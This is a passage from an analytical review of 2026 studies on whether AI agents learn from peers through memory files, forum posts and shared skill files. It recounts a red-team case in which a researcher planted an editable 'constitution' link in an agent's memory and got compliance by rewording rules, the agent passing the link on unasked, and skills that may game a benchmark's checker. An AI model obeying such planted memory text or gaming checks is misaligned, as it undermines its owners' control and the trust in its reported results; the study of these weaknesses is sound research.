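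*Cognitive learning* involves gaining genuine understanding or a skill, and is much harder to show. At a minimum, the agent should do well on tasks that the saved text doesn't mention. For example, an agent that had saved the tip about invitations might also start checking the time zone of a train departure or an application deadline. Even then, a sceptic could reply that the model's weights already contained this knowledge and the note only triggered its use. Since the weights haven't changed, this objection is hard to rule out from behaviour alone.

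Chen's group places its findings at the level of discourse and makes no claims about cognitive learning. It also finds some evidence of operational adaptation in agents' references to earlier posts in the community. That evidence is weak, because an agent can refer to an earlier post it has just seen in the feed without having saved anything.

The comment "Saving this to my local learnings", which the researchers coded as an application of the lesson, has the same problem. The agent may have saved the tip and used it, saved it and never opened the file again, or posted the comment and done nothing else. People often leave similar comments under tutorials, so a language model could produce one as a polite reply. Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of the comments they collected as having little substance, a category that includes social acknowledgements and stock responses.

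Researchers who have an agent's logs can easily check whether it wrote to a file after announcing that it was saving something. For example, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a companion page to a laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, counts 707 edits that three agents made to text files over 22 days in February, 71 of them to MEMORY.md.

### Doug teaches Mira to download a paper

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory study. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a handful of OpenClaw agents, often trying to make them misbehave. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on separate virtual machines, and the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the model for both. They shared a Discord server and an owner, Andy, so they were less independent than two unconnected agents on Moltbook.

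Case study 9 tested whether one agent could teach another. With human help, Doug had worked out how to download research papers. On 2 February the researchers prompted it to share with Mira what it had learned.

Doug began with general instructions, including a standard command for fetching a PDF from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. Mira tried them, but its machine had no web browser, and the downloaded file was only 1.9 kilobytes, far too small for a paper. The file contained a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Mira then tried another tool on the paper's summary page and got a CAPTCHA there too. Mira attributed this to arXiv often blocking requests from data centres, where both agents' machines were.

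Mira asked how Doug dealt with this. Doug replied that it had downloaded the same paper that day without trouble, perhaps by luck. It suggested that Andy send the PDF over Discord, or that Mira try a different arXiv address or solve the CAPTCHA in a browser once Mira had one. Doug also described the browser software on its own machine and posted the configuration script. Mira tried the other address, and it worked.

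Shapira and colleagues describe Doug's advice as progressing from a bare command to rules of thumb, and then to detailed knowledge of its own setup. This progression is a good argument for exchange between agents over one-way posts. The command failed because it didn't account for Mira's circumstances, and Doug could offer something better only after Mira reported exactly what went wrong. On Moltbook, where agents rarely reply to each other's comments, a tip that fails on the reader's machine will usually get no follow-up.

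The case also supports less than the researchers claim. They say the exchange enhanced Mira's general capacity by equipping it with a browser for future tasks, but the printed conversation ends when the alternative address works, before Mira has installed any browser. That web address solved the problem, and Mira might have found it without help. The researchers did not test Mira later with another paper or compare it with an agent left to solve the problem alone. They say they aimed only to document apparent cooperation. The episode shows that an agent can use another's advice within a conversation, in a single case that humans set up.

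### A safety policy that nobody could find in the files

The next day, 3 February, the same two agents had a more spontaneous exchange (case study 16 in the paper). Natalie Shapira had separately asked each agent to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy then sent a routine reminder to check emails and handle all replies. Afterward, both agents posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel and read each other's.

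Doug warned Mira that the request was part of a pattern. Shapira had started with ordinary conversation about research, then asked for directory listings, and finally asked the agents to move files. Doug called this social engineering, meaning manipulation to obtain access or information. Mira asked Andy whether it should be more cautious, then accepted Doug's reading. It announced as a "lesson learned" that being a genuine research contact doesn't entitle someone to make requests about the file system, and said it would refuse such requests from Shapira in future.

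The original *Agents of Chaos* paper reports that the agents updated their behaviour. A revised web version says only that they attempted to, because the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. The researchers don't know whether Mira would have followed the policy when a similar request came. On Chen's scale, the conversation is clear evidence at the level of discourse, but operational adaptation remains unproven without that record. Someone reading only the chat log would probably have concluded that Mira had learned something lasting.

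In another case from the study, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash on 11 February to keep a link in its memory file to a jointly written "constitution", which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added new rules and told Ash to read the document and act on it. According to the study's revised version, Ash refused about half the time, but it complied in every case once the researcher reworded the rules. Ash also passed the link to another agent without being asked. The saved link let the researcher influence Ash in later sessions, although Ash still needed a reminder to read the document.

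### Did agents converge on the same memory system?

If many agents had rearranged their files because of what peers posted, that would be peer transfer on a large scale. In the month-long study of agent platforms, Chen and colleagues base their claim of convergence on posts in which agents compared setups and on the researchers' own experience of running agents. A single researcher coded the material, and the paper does not report how many agents used the system.

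Shared software is the simplest explanation, since OpenClaw's default files are in place before an agent reads its first post. Chen's group acknowledges in its limitations section that the agents evolved from a common starting point rather than converging towards one. Switching programs may not remove this influence because, according to Zhang and colleagues, seven related programs, among them CoPaw and NanoClaw, share OpenClaw's basic design, including files of lasting notes.

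Agents may also make similar choices because they use the same language models. If two owners ask the same model how an agent should organise its notes, they will probably get similar answers even if neither agent has visited a forum. Owners can also spread a design from one setup to another. They write their agents' instructions and edit the memory files, so an owner who reads about a clever arrangement can set it up, and the agent may then describe it on Moltbook as its own.

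The best evidence that agents exchanged ideas is that they debated alternatives. One agent proposed dividing memory into the current thread, condensed records and core directives. During one 24-hour period, three of the five highest-ranked posts were about related weaknesses of memory. In one, an agent argued that memory files record events but leave out the judgement behind decisions. In another, an agent reported that rereading its own files had given it false recollections. In the third, an agent said that forgetting makes useful information easier to find. Chen's group thinks that agents were reading these posts and building on them, but acknowledges that the sequence may imitate human discussions in the models' training data.

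Agents debated different designs, but that doesn't show that any reader adopted one. Even the agent that claimed a 95% saving from vector search may have differed less from the standard system than it seems, because OpenClaw already came with a tool for searching memory files by meaning, which is what vector search usually does.

On the available evidence, shared software explains the similarity between agents' memory schemes better than learning from one another's posts does. Dated copies of the agents' workspace folders could show which explanation is right. Learning from the post would be a convincing explanation if the three-part scheme appeared in readers' files soon after the post, and much less often in the files of similar agents that hadn't seen it.

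### The comparison that would show peer transfer

Even with perfect records of one agent, researchers can't tell what it would have done without the forum. To find out, they need to randomly assign groups of matched agents, with the same model, software version, starting files and practice tasks, to three conditions.

| Group | Forum | Own saved notes | Use of the computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
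| Forum access | Yes | Yes | Practice, reading and posting |
| Own notes only | No | Yes | Practice |
| Neither | No | No | Practice, with nothing saved between sessions |

After the practice period, every agent would attempt new tasks in a fresh session, with its files frozen and the forum switched off. Any benefit from the forum would have to come from what the agent had saved. Comparing the own-notes group with the group that had neither would measure the value of keeping notes, and comparing the forum group with the own-notes group would measure what peers added. Owners would have to leave the agents' files alone throughout, or they could carry lessons from one group to another.

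The groups need equal compute because reading a forum takes tokens that an agent could have used for practice. If the forum group got more tokens, it might do better for that reason alone.

Suppose each group attempts 100 new tasks, and the success rates are 70% with forum access, 65% with own notes and 55% with neither. Keeping notes would then account for 10 of the 15 points between forum access and neither. The remaining 5 points could easily be chance, because the standard error of that difference is √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 100), or 6.6 points. Detecting a true 5-point difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,400 tasks per group. The tasks would have to be spread over many agents, since all the results from one agent depend on what that agent happened to save.

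*Who Remembers What?* (2026) already used parts of this design. It froze agents' memory stores after three rounds of learning and tested them on 20 unseen tasks. Giving agents an empty store and restating the users' preferences raised the pass rate by 3.1 to 5.0 points, and three of the four learned stores added another 2.5 to 4.5. Without the empty-store control, the researchers would have credited the whole gain to memory. When they assigned each user's entries to the wrong user, agents passed as many tasks as before, but their retention of individual preferences fell to 21–33%. Knowledge about tasks therefore helped any user, while personal conventions helped only the user they came from, and a how-to post on a forum is likely to contain both.

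The experimental forum in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) is better than Moltbook for recording what agents read. It logs every read and write by each agent, so a researcher can see which agents opened a post. It also automatically attaches the author's best score so far to each post, where readers can see it.

An experiment of this kind should measure behaviour and performance separately, because one can change without the other. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) gave each agent one passage of evidence and let it ask peers for answers. Agents that started with a memory of their peers consulted others more often and were better at choosing whom to ask, but the researchers detected no improvement in the accuracy of the agents' final answers.

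## Does taking part change what agents write?

Outsiders can't open an agent's memory file, but they can compare its later posts with its earlier ones. If agents learn from each other, their posts might become more like the ones they comment on or the ones that win votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for both changes in Moltbook's first twelve days and found neither. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the first month and concluded that agents respond strongly to votes and adopt the norms of their communities.

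The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Data from later months suggest that agents repeat themselves more as the weeks pass, but that their writing becomes only slightly more like their peers', if at all.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Both studies used a small language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Posts about similar things get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the posts are:

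cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of the arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The average of many embeddings, called a centroid, represents what an agent wrote about over some period.

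Embeddings mostly capture subject and wording. "Back up your memory file every day" and "Never back up your memory file" would probably score as very similar, even though an agent that switched from the first to the second would have reversed its advice.

### Do agents drift towards the crowd?

Li, Li and Zhou analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February, after removing any post repeated more than 1,000 times. For each agent with at least ten posts, they split the posts into an earlier and a later half and calculated a centroid for each, E and L. They defined drift as the distance between the two:

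drift = 1 − cos(E, L)

They also checked whether agents moved towards G, the centroid of all posts on the site:

movement towards the centre = cos(L, G) − cos(E, G)

Agents' writing generally drifted only modestly. Agents were as likely to move away from the centre as towards it, and their shifts had no common direction. The most active agents drifted least, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents settle into a persona early.

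Much of that last pattern could be a statistical effect, because a centroid based on few posts is noisy. Suppose an agent never changes, and its posts have an average pairwise similarity of 0.5. With n posts in each half, its measured drift will still be about 1 − 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/n). That is 0.17 for five posts and 0.02 for fifty. Li, Li and Zhou mention small samples as a possible reason for the greater variation among less active agents.

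### Do agents write more of what wins votes?

To test this, the researchers took blocks of, for example, ten consecutive posts by one agent. They calculated centroids for the three highest-scoring posts (T), the three lowest-scoring (B), the whole block (C) and the agent's next ten posts (N). With distance again defined as 1 − cos, the measure is:

Δtop = distance(N, T) − distance(C, T)

Δbottom = distance(N, B) − distance(C, B)

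Net Progress = Δbottom − Δtop

Suppose an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15, while its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Its Net Progress is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, and a positive value means the agent moved towards what had scored well. The researchers also shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation to find what values to expect when votes make no difference.

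The real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped the shuffled ones. Comparing short runs of words instead of embeddings gave the same result, so agents weren't copying the phrasing of their popular posts either.

However, the votes may have contained too little information to learn from. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook until 6 May and found a median post score of 0. If scores were similarly flat in the first twelve days, most posts in many blocks would have tied, making the choice of the top three nearly arbitrary. The test would then find no effect even for an agent that did try to please voters. The result is good evidence that votes weren't steering content on Moltbook, but weaker evidence that agents would ignore clear feedback.

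### Do agents move towards the posts they comment on?

For each comment, Li, Li and Zhou compared the post that the agent commented on with the agent's own posts before and after, typically 20 on each side:

influence = average similarity after − average similarity before

A positive value could just mean that the whole site had taken up a new subject, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a sample of the comments, using a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

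In this invented example, an agent comments on a post about backing up memory files. The example uses three posts on each side instead of 20.

| Compared with | Similarity of three posts before | Mean | Similarity of three posts after | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post it commented on | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.06 |
| A random post from that day | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 | 0.23 | +0.05 |

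The agent's writing moved 0.06 closer to the post it commented on, but it moved almost as far towards a post it had not commented on (second row), perhaps because everyone was discussing lost memories that week after a software fault. The comment might explain only the remaining 0.01, and one case is not enough to show that commenting has an effect.

On Moltbook, changes in agents' writing centred on zero and looked similar to the random baseline, whether measured with embeddings or runs of words. The paper calls this "interaction without influence".

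The test has two limitations. Authors in this dataset averaged about 7.5 posts each, so an agent with 20 posts on either side of a comment was unusually active. The ten busiest commenters also wrote about 42% of all comments, and an account that comments tens of thousands of times in twelve days is unlikely to be a person's assistant seeking advice.

The random post is also an imperfect control. Agents probably comment on posts similar to what they are already writing, so the similarity starts high and tends to fall as they move on to other subjects. This fall could hide a small influence from the post. A better control would be an equally similar post that the agent had not commented on. The paper reports distributions without average effects or margins of error, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

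The researchers also published 45 posts on Moltbook asking for recommendations of influential agents or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid references to accounts or posts.

### Do agents post more after a popular post?

MoltNet combines ten public datasets into one covering 148,335 agents, just over a million posts and 3.2 million comments from 27 January to 28 February. To study the effect of votes, Feng and colleagues found each agent's highest-voted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it.

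Among about 45,000 agents, this share was around 60% for those with the most karma, the site's running total of votes. It was about 35% for agents with 5 karma, the midpoint of the ranking. The paper concludes that agents post more after social rewards, especially if they are popular.

These percentages are weak evidence for that. If votes had no effect and an agent's top post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the average share of its posts that came after the top one would be (n − 1) / 2n. That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 43% for one with seven and just under 50% for one with hundreds. Agents with little karma often have few posts, so 35% is roughly what chance would produce.

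The 60% among popular agents may only mean that their top posts came early, when the forum was much busier. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its best result on day 12 will end up at 60% without changing its pace. *Form Without Function* also traced February's jump in posting to new instructions from the site. Feng's group describes no comparison with agents whose posts were similar but got fewer votes.

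### Do agents drift away from their profiles?

Many Moltbook accounts have a short profile describing the agent's persona and interests. Feng and colleagues compared posts with profiles for 9,214 agents that had at least three posts and a profile of at least 50 characters. Average similarity was 0.345 before the agent's highest-voted post and 0.256 afterwards, a fall of about 26%. Posts became less similar to the profile for 71% of these agents, and this was more common among those with higher scores.

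That is a large change, but votes needn't have caused it. New members often begin by introducing themselves, so their first posts naturally resemble their profiles. The paper's own figures show a decline that doesn't depend on a popular post. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of all posts and comments to the profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. (These values aren't directly comparable with 0.345 and 0.256, which cover posts alone and a different set of agents.)

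Token minting could also account for much of the fall. Token posts made up 57.2% of the dataset, and the stated criteria for this test don't exclude them. If a line of minting code had a similarity of 0.05 to a typical profile, and an agent's other posts stayed at 0.345, minting would need to be only 30% of its later posts to lower the average to 0.256.

Agents' profiles are weakly related to what they write. Feng and colleagues compared posts and comments with the profiles of random agents, and set a threshold at the similarity that 5% of these pairs exceeded. When compared with the author's own profile, 5.8% of posts exceeded the threshold, barely more than chance, though 11% of comments did. *Form Without Function* similarly reports that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

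### Do communities have norms?

Feng and colleagues used embeddings to group posts from 189 submolts into 861 clusters. They then used a language model to check whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster followed a format specific to that submolt, such as always listing an item, its price and its condition. The model classified 406 clusters (47%) as following such a format, and 130 submolts (69%) had at least one such cluster.

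This shows that formats recur, but not that agents adopt them. The ten posts nearest the centre of a cluster are by design among the most alike. A single bot that repeats a template could produce such a cluster, and 30.4% of posts in the dataset had a title that occurred at least three times. To show adoption, the researchers would need to find agents that wrote differently before they joined and then took up the local format.

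There is better evidence that agents react to what they read. The researchers found 886 posts that discussed the flood of token minting in submolts meant for other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints. Hostility also seemed to spread within threads. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. Some subjects may provoke hostility in both the post and the comments, but language models that respond to the text in their context would also be expected to produce this pattern, even if they remembered nothing afterwards.

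### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Li, Li and Zhou | MoltNet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 28 February |
| What might change | Subject and wording of an agent's posts | Number of posts, similarity to profile, shared formats |
| Compared with | Shuffled votes and random posts from the same day | The agent's own earlier posts, or no comparison |
| Token posts | Removed if repeated over 1,000 times | More than half of all posts |

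The studies' findings mostly don't conflict. An agent can post twice as often about the same subjects, or start writing its posts as checklists, without moving towards other agents' topics. It can also drift away from its profile without becoming more like other agents. The dates each study covers also matter. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, and the next day MoltNet recorded 356,389 token posts, about 60% of all the token posts in its dataset.

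The two studies disagree about whether votes change what agents write. Li, Li and Zhou's method is better suited to testing this because it checks whether agents' writing moved towards the posts that did well, and compares the result with what shuffled votes would give. MoltNet shows only that agents' posts were different after their most popular one. Neither study gives good evidence that votes influenced which subjects agents wrote about, and the evidence that votes made them post more is weak.

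### What longer data show

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June and focused on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They measured how much each agent's output varied within a week, and how much it differed from the most similar output of other agents that week. On both scales, 0 means identical text and about 0.89 is typical of unrelated Reddit posts.

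The variety in agents' output fell by 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, from a typical level of around 0.49. Comparing newer and older agents within the same calendar week gave a similar result, so site-wide changes don't explain the drop. Distance from peers also fell, but only by 0.0024 a week, from about 0.32. In the same-week comparison, that decline was even smaller and could have been zero. Most agents (65%) became less varied, while only 45% moved closer to their peers. Neither measure fell among Reddit users over the same period.

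This doesn't contradict Li, Li and Zhou, because an average shift of 0.0024 a week would be nearly undetectable in twelve days of data. The larger effect, agents repeating themselves, doesn't require peers and may come from an owner's fixed instructions or from an agent rereading its own notes. One owner told Lai's group that his agent kept responding to the same things until he gave it broader instructions.

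*Attraction, Not Adaptation* tested whether agents in the same submolt come to write alike. Posts became significantly more similar in 12 of 42 submolts and significantly less similar in eight, including m/memory. Submolts also developed more distinct vocabularies. But among agents active for at least ten weeks, none of the submolts that had converged overall showed significant convergence.

The paper attributes changes in communities to changes in their membership. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the submolt they joined, compared with 0.34 to another chosen at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed longer, but only by about two days (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40).

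The retention difference is too small to explain much, and the newcomer result has another possible explanation. An agent may have read several posts in a submolt just before writing its first one there, so it could be adapting on the spot rather than arriving with a compatible style. Comparing its earlier posts elsewhere would help, but Feng's group found that 85.6% of agents took part in only one submolt, so most have no such posts. The result for long-staying agents is more convincing. It suggests that even months on a forum don't by themselves make agents write more alike. Li, Li and Zhou similarly found that agents' posts didn't become more like the crowd's in the first twelve days.

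The paper describes this as less surprising because it assumes Moltbook agents have no explicit memory of their past. That assumption is wrong for OpenClaw's default setup, which keeps a memory file and daily logs.

Saved experience can change how an agent behaves. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated society of 50 agents ten times, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. When the researchers gave one agent another's memories, its measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the personas instead.

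This was a much stronger intervention than reading a post, since the recipient got everything the donor had chosen to record. But the result suggests that the lack of influence on Moltbook isn't due to a fixed limit of language models. Agents there may have saved very little of what they read, or saved it where it didn't load when they wrote their next post. The Moltbook studies can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they average over agents running on many different models.

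### What posts can't reveal

An agent can learn something useful from a peer without changing what it posts. Suppose an agent comments on the physician's podcast skill, installs it, and has a recording of medical news ready for its own owner every morning, but keeps writing about consciousness on Moltbook. Its drift would be close to zero, its influence score would be no higher than the random baseline, and its profile would still match its posts.

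The opposite error is just as easy to make. An agent might read the same thread, write about podcasts for weeks, and never install anything. Its influence score would be high even though it could do nothing new for its owner. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the matched-group experiment described earlier, which tests agents on tasks.

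## Do shared skill files make agents better at tasks?

Skill files can make agents considerably better at tasks if people choose suitable ones. Across 18 combinations of model and software, human-selected skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Agents gain little or nothing from skills they write for themselves before attempting a task or have to find in a large public collection. In April 2026, a team at Alibaba reported that agents also improve when a central system pools their experience and revises their skills every night. However, some of that improvement appeared after nights when no skill had changed.

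### Agents with and without skills

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the 18-way comparison on 87 tasks, including intrusion detection, laboratory analysis and work with company filings. Each agent attempted every task three times with the task's skills installed and three times without, and a program checked the results. The harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools and files) were OpenHands, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The comparison did not include OpenClaw.

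All 18 combinations did better with skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Because a strong agent has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated how much of the remaining gap the skills closed:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

With skills, GPT-5.5's score in OpenHands rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, and the weaker MiniMax M3's rose from 29.7% to 53.0%. MiniMax gained more points, but both models closed about a third of the gap to 100%.

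| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Programming | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
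| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

The researchers think skills help most with specialised procedures that models rarely saw in training, and least in fields such as programming that models already know well.

Ten of the 87 tasks account for nearly half of the overall gain. They improved by 67 points on average, while the other 77 improved by about 10. In one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. The skills for the ten most improved tasks contained details that an agent couldn't easily work out, such as well-tuned settings, quirks of a data source, or the exact file format the checking program required. Some of the gain may therefore come from satisfying the checking program rather than from better analysis.

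The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much skills would help on a typical task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. It better describes how much good skills help on tasks where skills matter. The researchers acknowledge that the study also had no control in which agents received an equally long but irrelevant text.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts (three for each of 18 combinations), which could easily be chance. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, agents did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills. When Li and colleagues examined failed attempts, they found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have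 taken on its own, or relied on software the agent couldn't debug.

More or longer skills did not produce larger gains. Scores rose 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, about 10 points on tasks with four or more, and only 0.7 points when the skills were written as comprehensive documentation. These figures compare different tasks, so the tasks with the longest documents may have been harder.

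### Skills that agents write for themselves

For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-selected skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others used up effort on writing them or followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong.

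The size of this loss depends on the procedure, since self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in the earlier edition. The agents were also at a disadvantage in the test because they wrote the skills before trying the task, whereas a skill on a forum often records something that has already worked, like the physician's podcast skill.

Repeated revision gives better results. *Skill∞* (2026) reports pass rates on SkillsBench of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with self-written skills, 56.4% with human-selected skills and 60.7% with skills optimised by its automatic method. The paper describes the optimised skills as task-specific, so they might not help with other tasks. The percentages are also hard to compare with those in other papers because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, along with some of the instructions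 and skills for tasks that stayed.

An agent can produce a skill that helps, but it seems to need feedback from real attempts to do so. A forum post shows only the finished skill, so readers can't tell how many attempts went into it.

### Finding a good skill among thousands

Li and colleagues counted just over two million skills across public sources, up from about 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026.

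SkillNet, the repository of more than 600,000 skills, rates them to make the choice easier. Liang and colleagues remove duplicates, discard incomplete or meaningless skills and sort the rest into ten categories. A language model then rates each skill as good, average or poor on five qualities: safety, completeness, executability (whether an agent can carry it out), ease of maintenance and cost. If a skill contains code, the system also runs that code in a sandbox.

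To check the model's ratings, three annotators with doctoral-level training in computer science independently rated 200 random skills. The model's ratings matched theirs almost perfectly. This shows that the model rates skills much as experts do, but not that highly rated skills improve an agent's work.

Liang's group also tested agents in three text-based simulations: household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Agents with SkillNet earned 40% higher rewards and needed 30% fewer steps. An owner's files and accounts are much less uniform than these simulations. Agents also still had trouble finding the right skills and combining several of them on the group's newer benchmark.

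*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) examined how having to search for skills affects agents' performance on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Agents did best when the researchers installed human-selected skills and told them to load every one. They did substantially worse when they had to find those skills in a collection of 34,000. When the collection didn't contain the human-selected skills, agents did little better than with no skills.

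Popularity isn't a reliable guide either. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 practical tasks, such as arranging a meeting by email or turning a football match into a report with video clips. Agents carry them out in working software, OpenClaw by default. For each of the six task categories, the researchers installed the three most downloaded skills from ClawHub and tested four models.

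| Model | Without skills | With popular skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 55.5% |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2% | 43.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| GLM 5 | 42.6% | 42.5% |

Scores on coding and creative tasks rose for all four models, while scores on safety tasks fell for all four, by up to 10.9 points. GPT-5.4's score on social tasks dropped from 87.6% without skills to 39.1% with them. Part of that drop is probably because the 87.6% was unusually high, since the paper elsewhere reports an average of 69.0% for GPT-5.4 in this category over three runs.

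GPT-5.4 gained 22.4 points on coding tasks with the three popular coding skills, but one of these was a guide to architecture for homeowners, students and professionals, presumably included because it matched a keyword. The guide almost certainly didn't help an agent write code to solve a jigsaw puzzle, so the gain must have come from the other two skills or from chance.

### How SkillClaw pools experience

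On a marketplace, every user's agent may run into the same fault in a skill and work around it separately. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system that collects these experiences and repairs the skill for everyone. It works in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, each agent works for its own user. SkillClaw records and uploads the whole session, including the request, the agent's commands, any errors and the final answer.
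2. SkillClaw summarises the sessions and groups them by the skills that the agents used. Sessions without a skill form a separate group.
3. An agent called the evolver compares the successful and failed sessions in each group. It can edit the skill, rewrite only the description, create a new skill or do nothing.
4. Overnight, SkillClaw runs the old and new versions of the skill on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the system accepts the new version only if it did better.
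5. SkillClaw sends the accepted skills to all agents before the next day.

SkillClaw needs the whole session because the final answer often doesn't show what went wrong. In one example, a user asked an agent to search their recent Slack messages for tasks they had to do. The agent had to guess how to connect to the message service, and it read every message in full. The revised skill included the correct connection details and instructions to scan the previews first, then open only the relevant messages.

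Grouping sessions by skill lets the evolver compare where the same instructions worked and where they failed. Ma and colleagues call this a "natural ablation" because the skill stays fixed while the circumstances vary. The comparison is imperfect because users and tasks also differ, so a failure may only mean that the task was harder. The evolver's instructions partly account for this by requiring it to keep whatever successful sessions support, separate faults in the skill from mistakes by the agent, and leave the skill alone when the evidence is weak.

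### What the scores show

Ma's group simulated eight users working at the same time over six days, with one round of the cycle each day. The users' agents attempted WildClawBench tasks using Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's own models, which also edited the skills and ran the nightly tests. The paper gives scores for four of the benchmark's six categories and leaves the other two, productivity and coding, for a later version.

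| Category | Tasks in the benchmark | Day 1 | Days 2–3 | Day 4 | Days 5–6 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.01% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 60.34% | 6.33 |
| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.73% | 30.00% | 34.55% | 34.55% | 11.82 |
| Creative synthesis | 11 | 11.57% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 21.80% | 10.23 |
| Safety and alignment | 10 | 24.00% | 24.00% | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 |

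The categories are small. If each score averages all the tasks in its category, the gains amount to between 0.4 and 1.3 extra tasks solved per category.

The scores also can't go down, because each one after Day 1 belongs to the best set of skills found so far. If a new version does worse, the old score stays in the table. This is probably why social interaction has exactly 60.34% for five days in a row, which would be unlikely if agents had repeated the tasks every day.

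This method can make random variation look like progress. On the third night, SkillClaw retested the search skills without changing them. The result was better than before, so the system accepted it, and the reported score rose from 30.00% to 34.55%. On the fourth night, a retest of unchanged safety skills raised the safety score from 24% to 32%. This was the entire gain in that category, because the edits SkillClaw had accepted on each of the first three nights hadn't changed the score. When a retest came out lower, as it did several times for social interaction, the system rejected it and kept the earlier score.

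If the skills never changed and repeated measurements had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of six would average about 5 points higher than the first. Ding and colleagues repeated the benchmark three times with four other models and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.9 points in these four categories.

The gains on Day 2 are more convincing, because they followed real edits and two of the three were larger than this effect would usually produce. Search scores rose 7.3 points after the addition of a skill that checks whether input files exist, and the 10.2-point rise in creative tasks came after the addition of one that checks the working folder. But the second skill checks a folder called /tmp_workspace, where WildClawBench keeps its files, so it could help an agent a lot on this test without helping an owner who keeps files somewhere else.

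SkillClaw seems to have used the same tasks for both improvement and testing. It took its nightly test tasks from the day's sessions, which consisted of benchmark tasks, and it reports scores on the same benchmark. The paper describes no tasks held out for a final test. The only social skill that passed the nightly test is named "03_task6", and its description matches the sixth social task in WildClawBench, which is about writing an update across departments. The category has six tasks, so a 38-point improvement on that one task would explain the whole 6.33-point gain.

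A smaller test in the paper has the same limitation, because it reports scores for the same three requests before and after editing, and none for new requests. The researchers wrote the three requests themselves, and the average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5% after one round of editing. The score for one request, saving a report, rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill contained details such as the output location. This is good evidence that a skill can record facts about a working environment that an agent would otherwise lack.

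Even if all the gains were real, pooling might not have caused them. Ma and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for one situation. One control would have SkillClaw revise each user's skills using only that user's sessions. Another would give a single user as many sessions as all eight had together. If the pooled version beat the first control but not the second, the benefit would come from the amount of experience rather than the variety of users.

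### The file called gt_boxes.json

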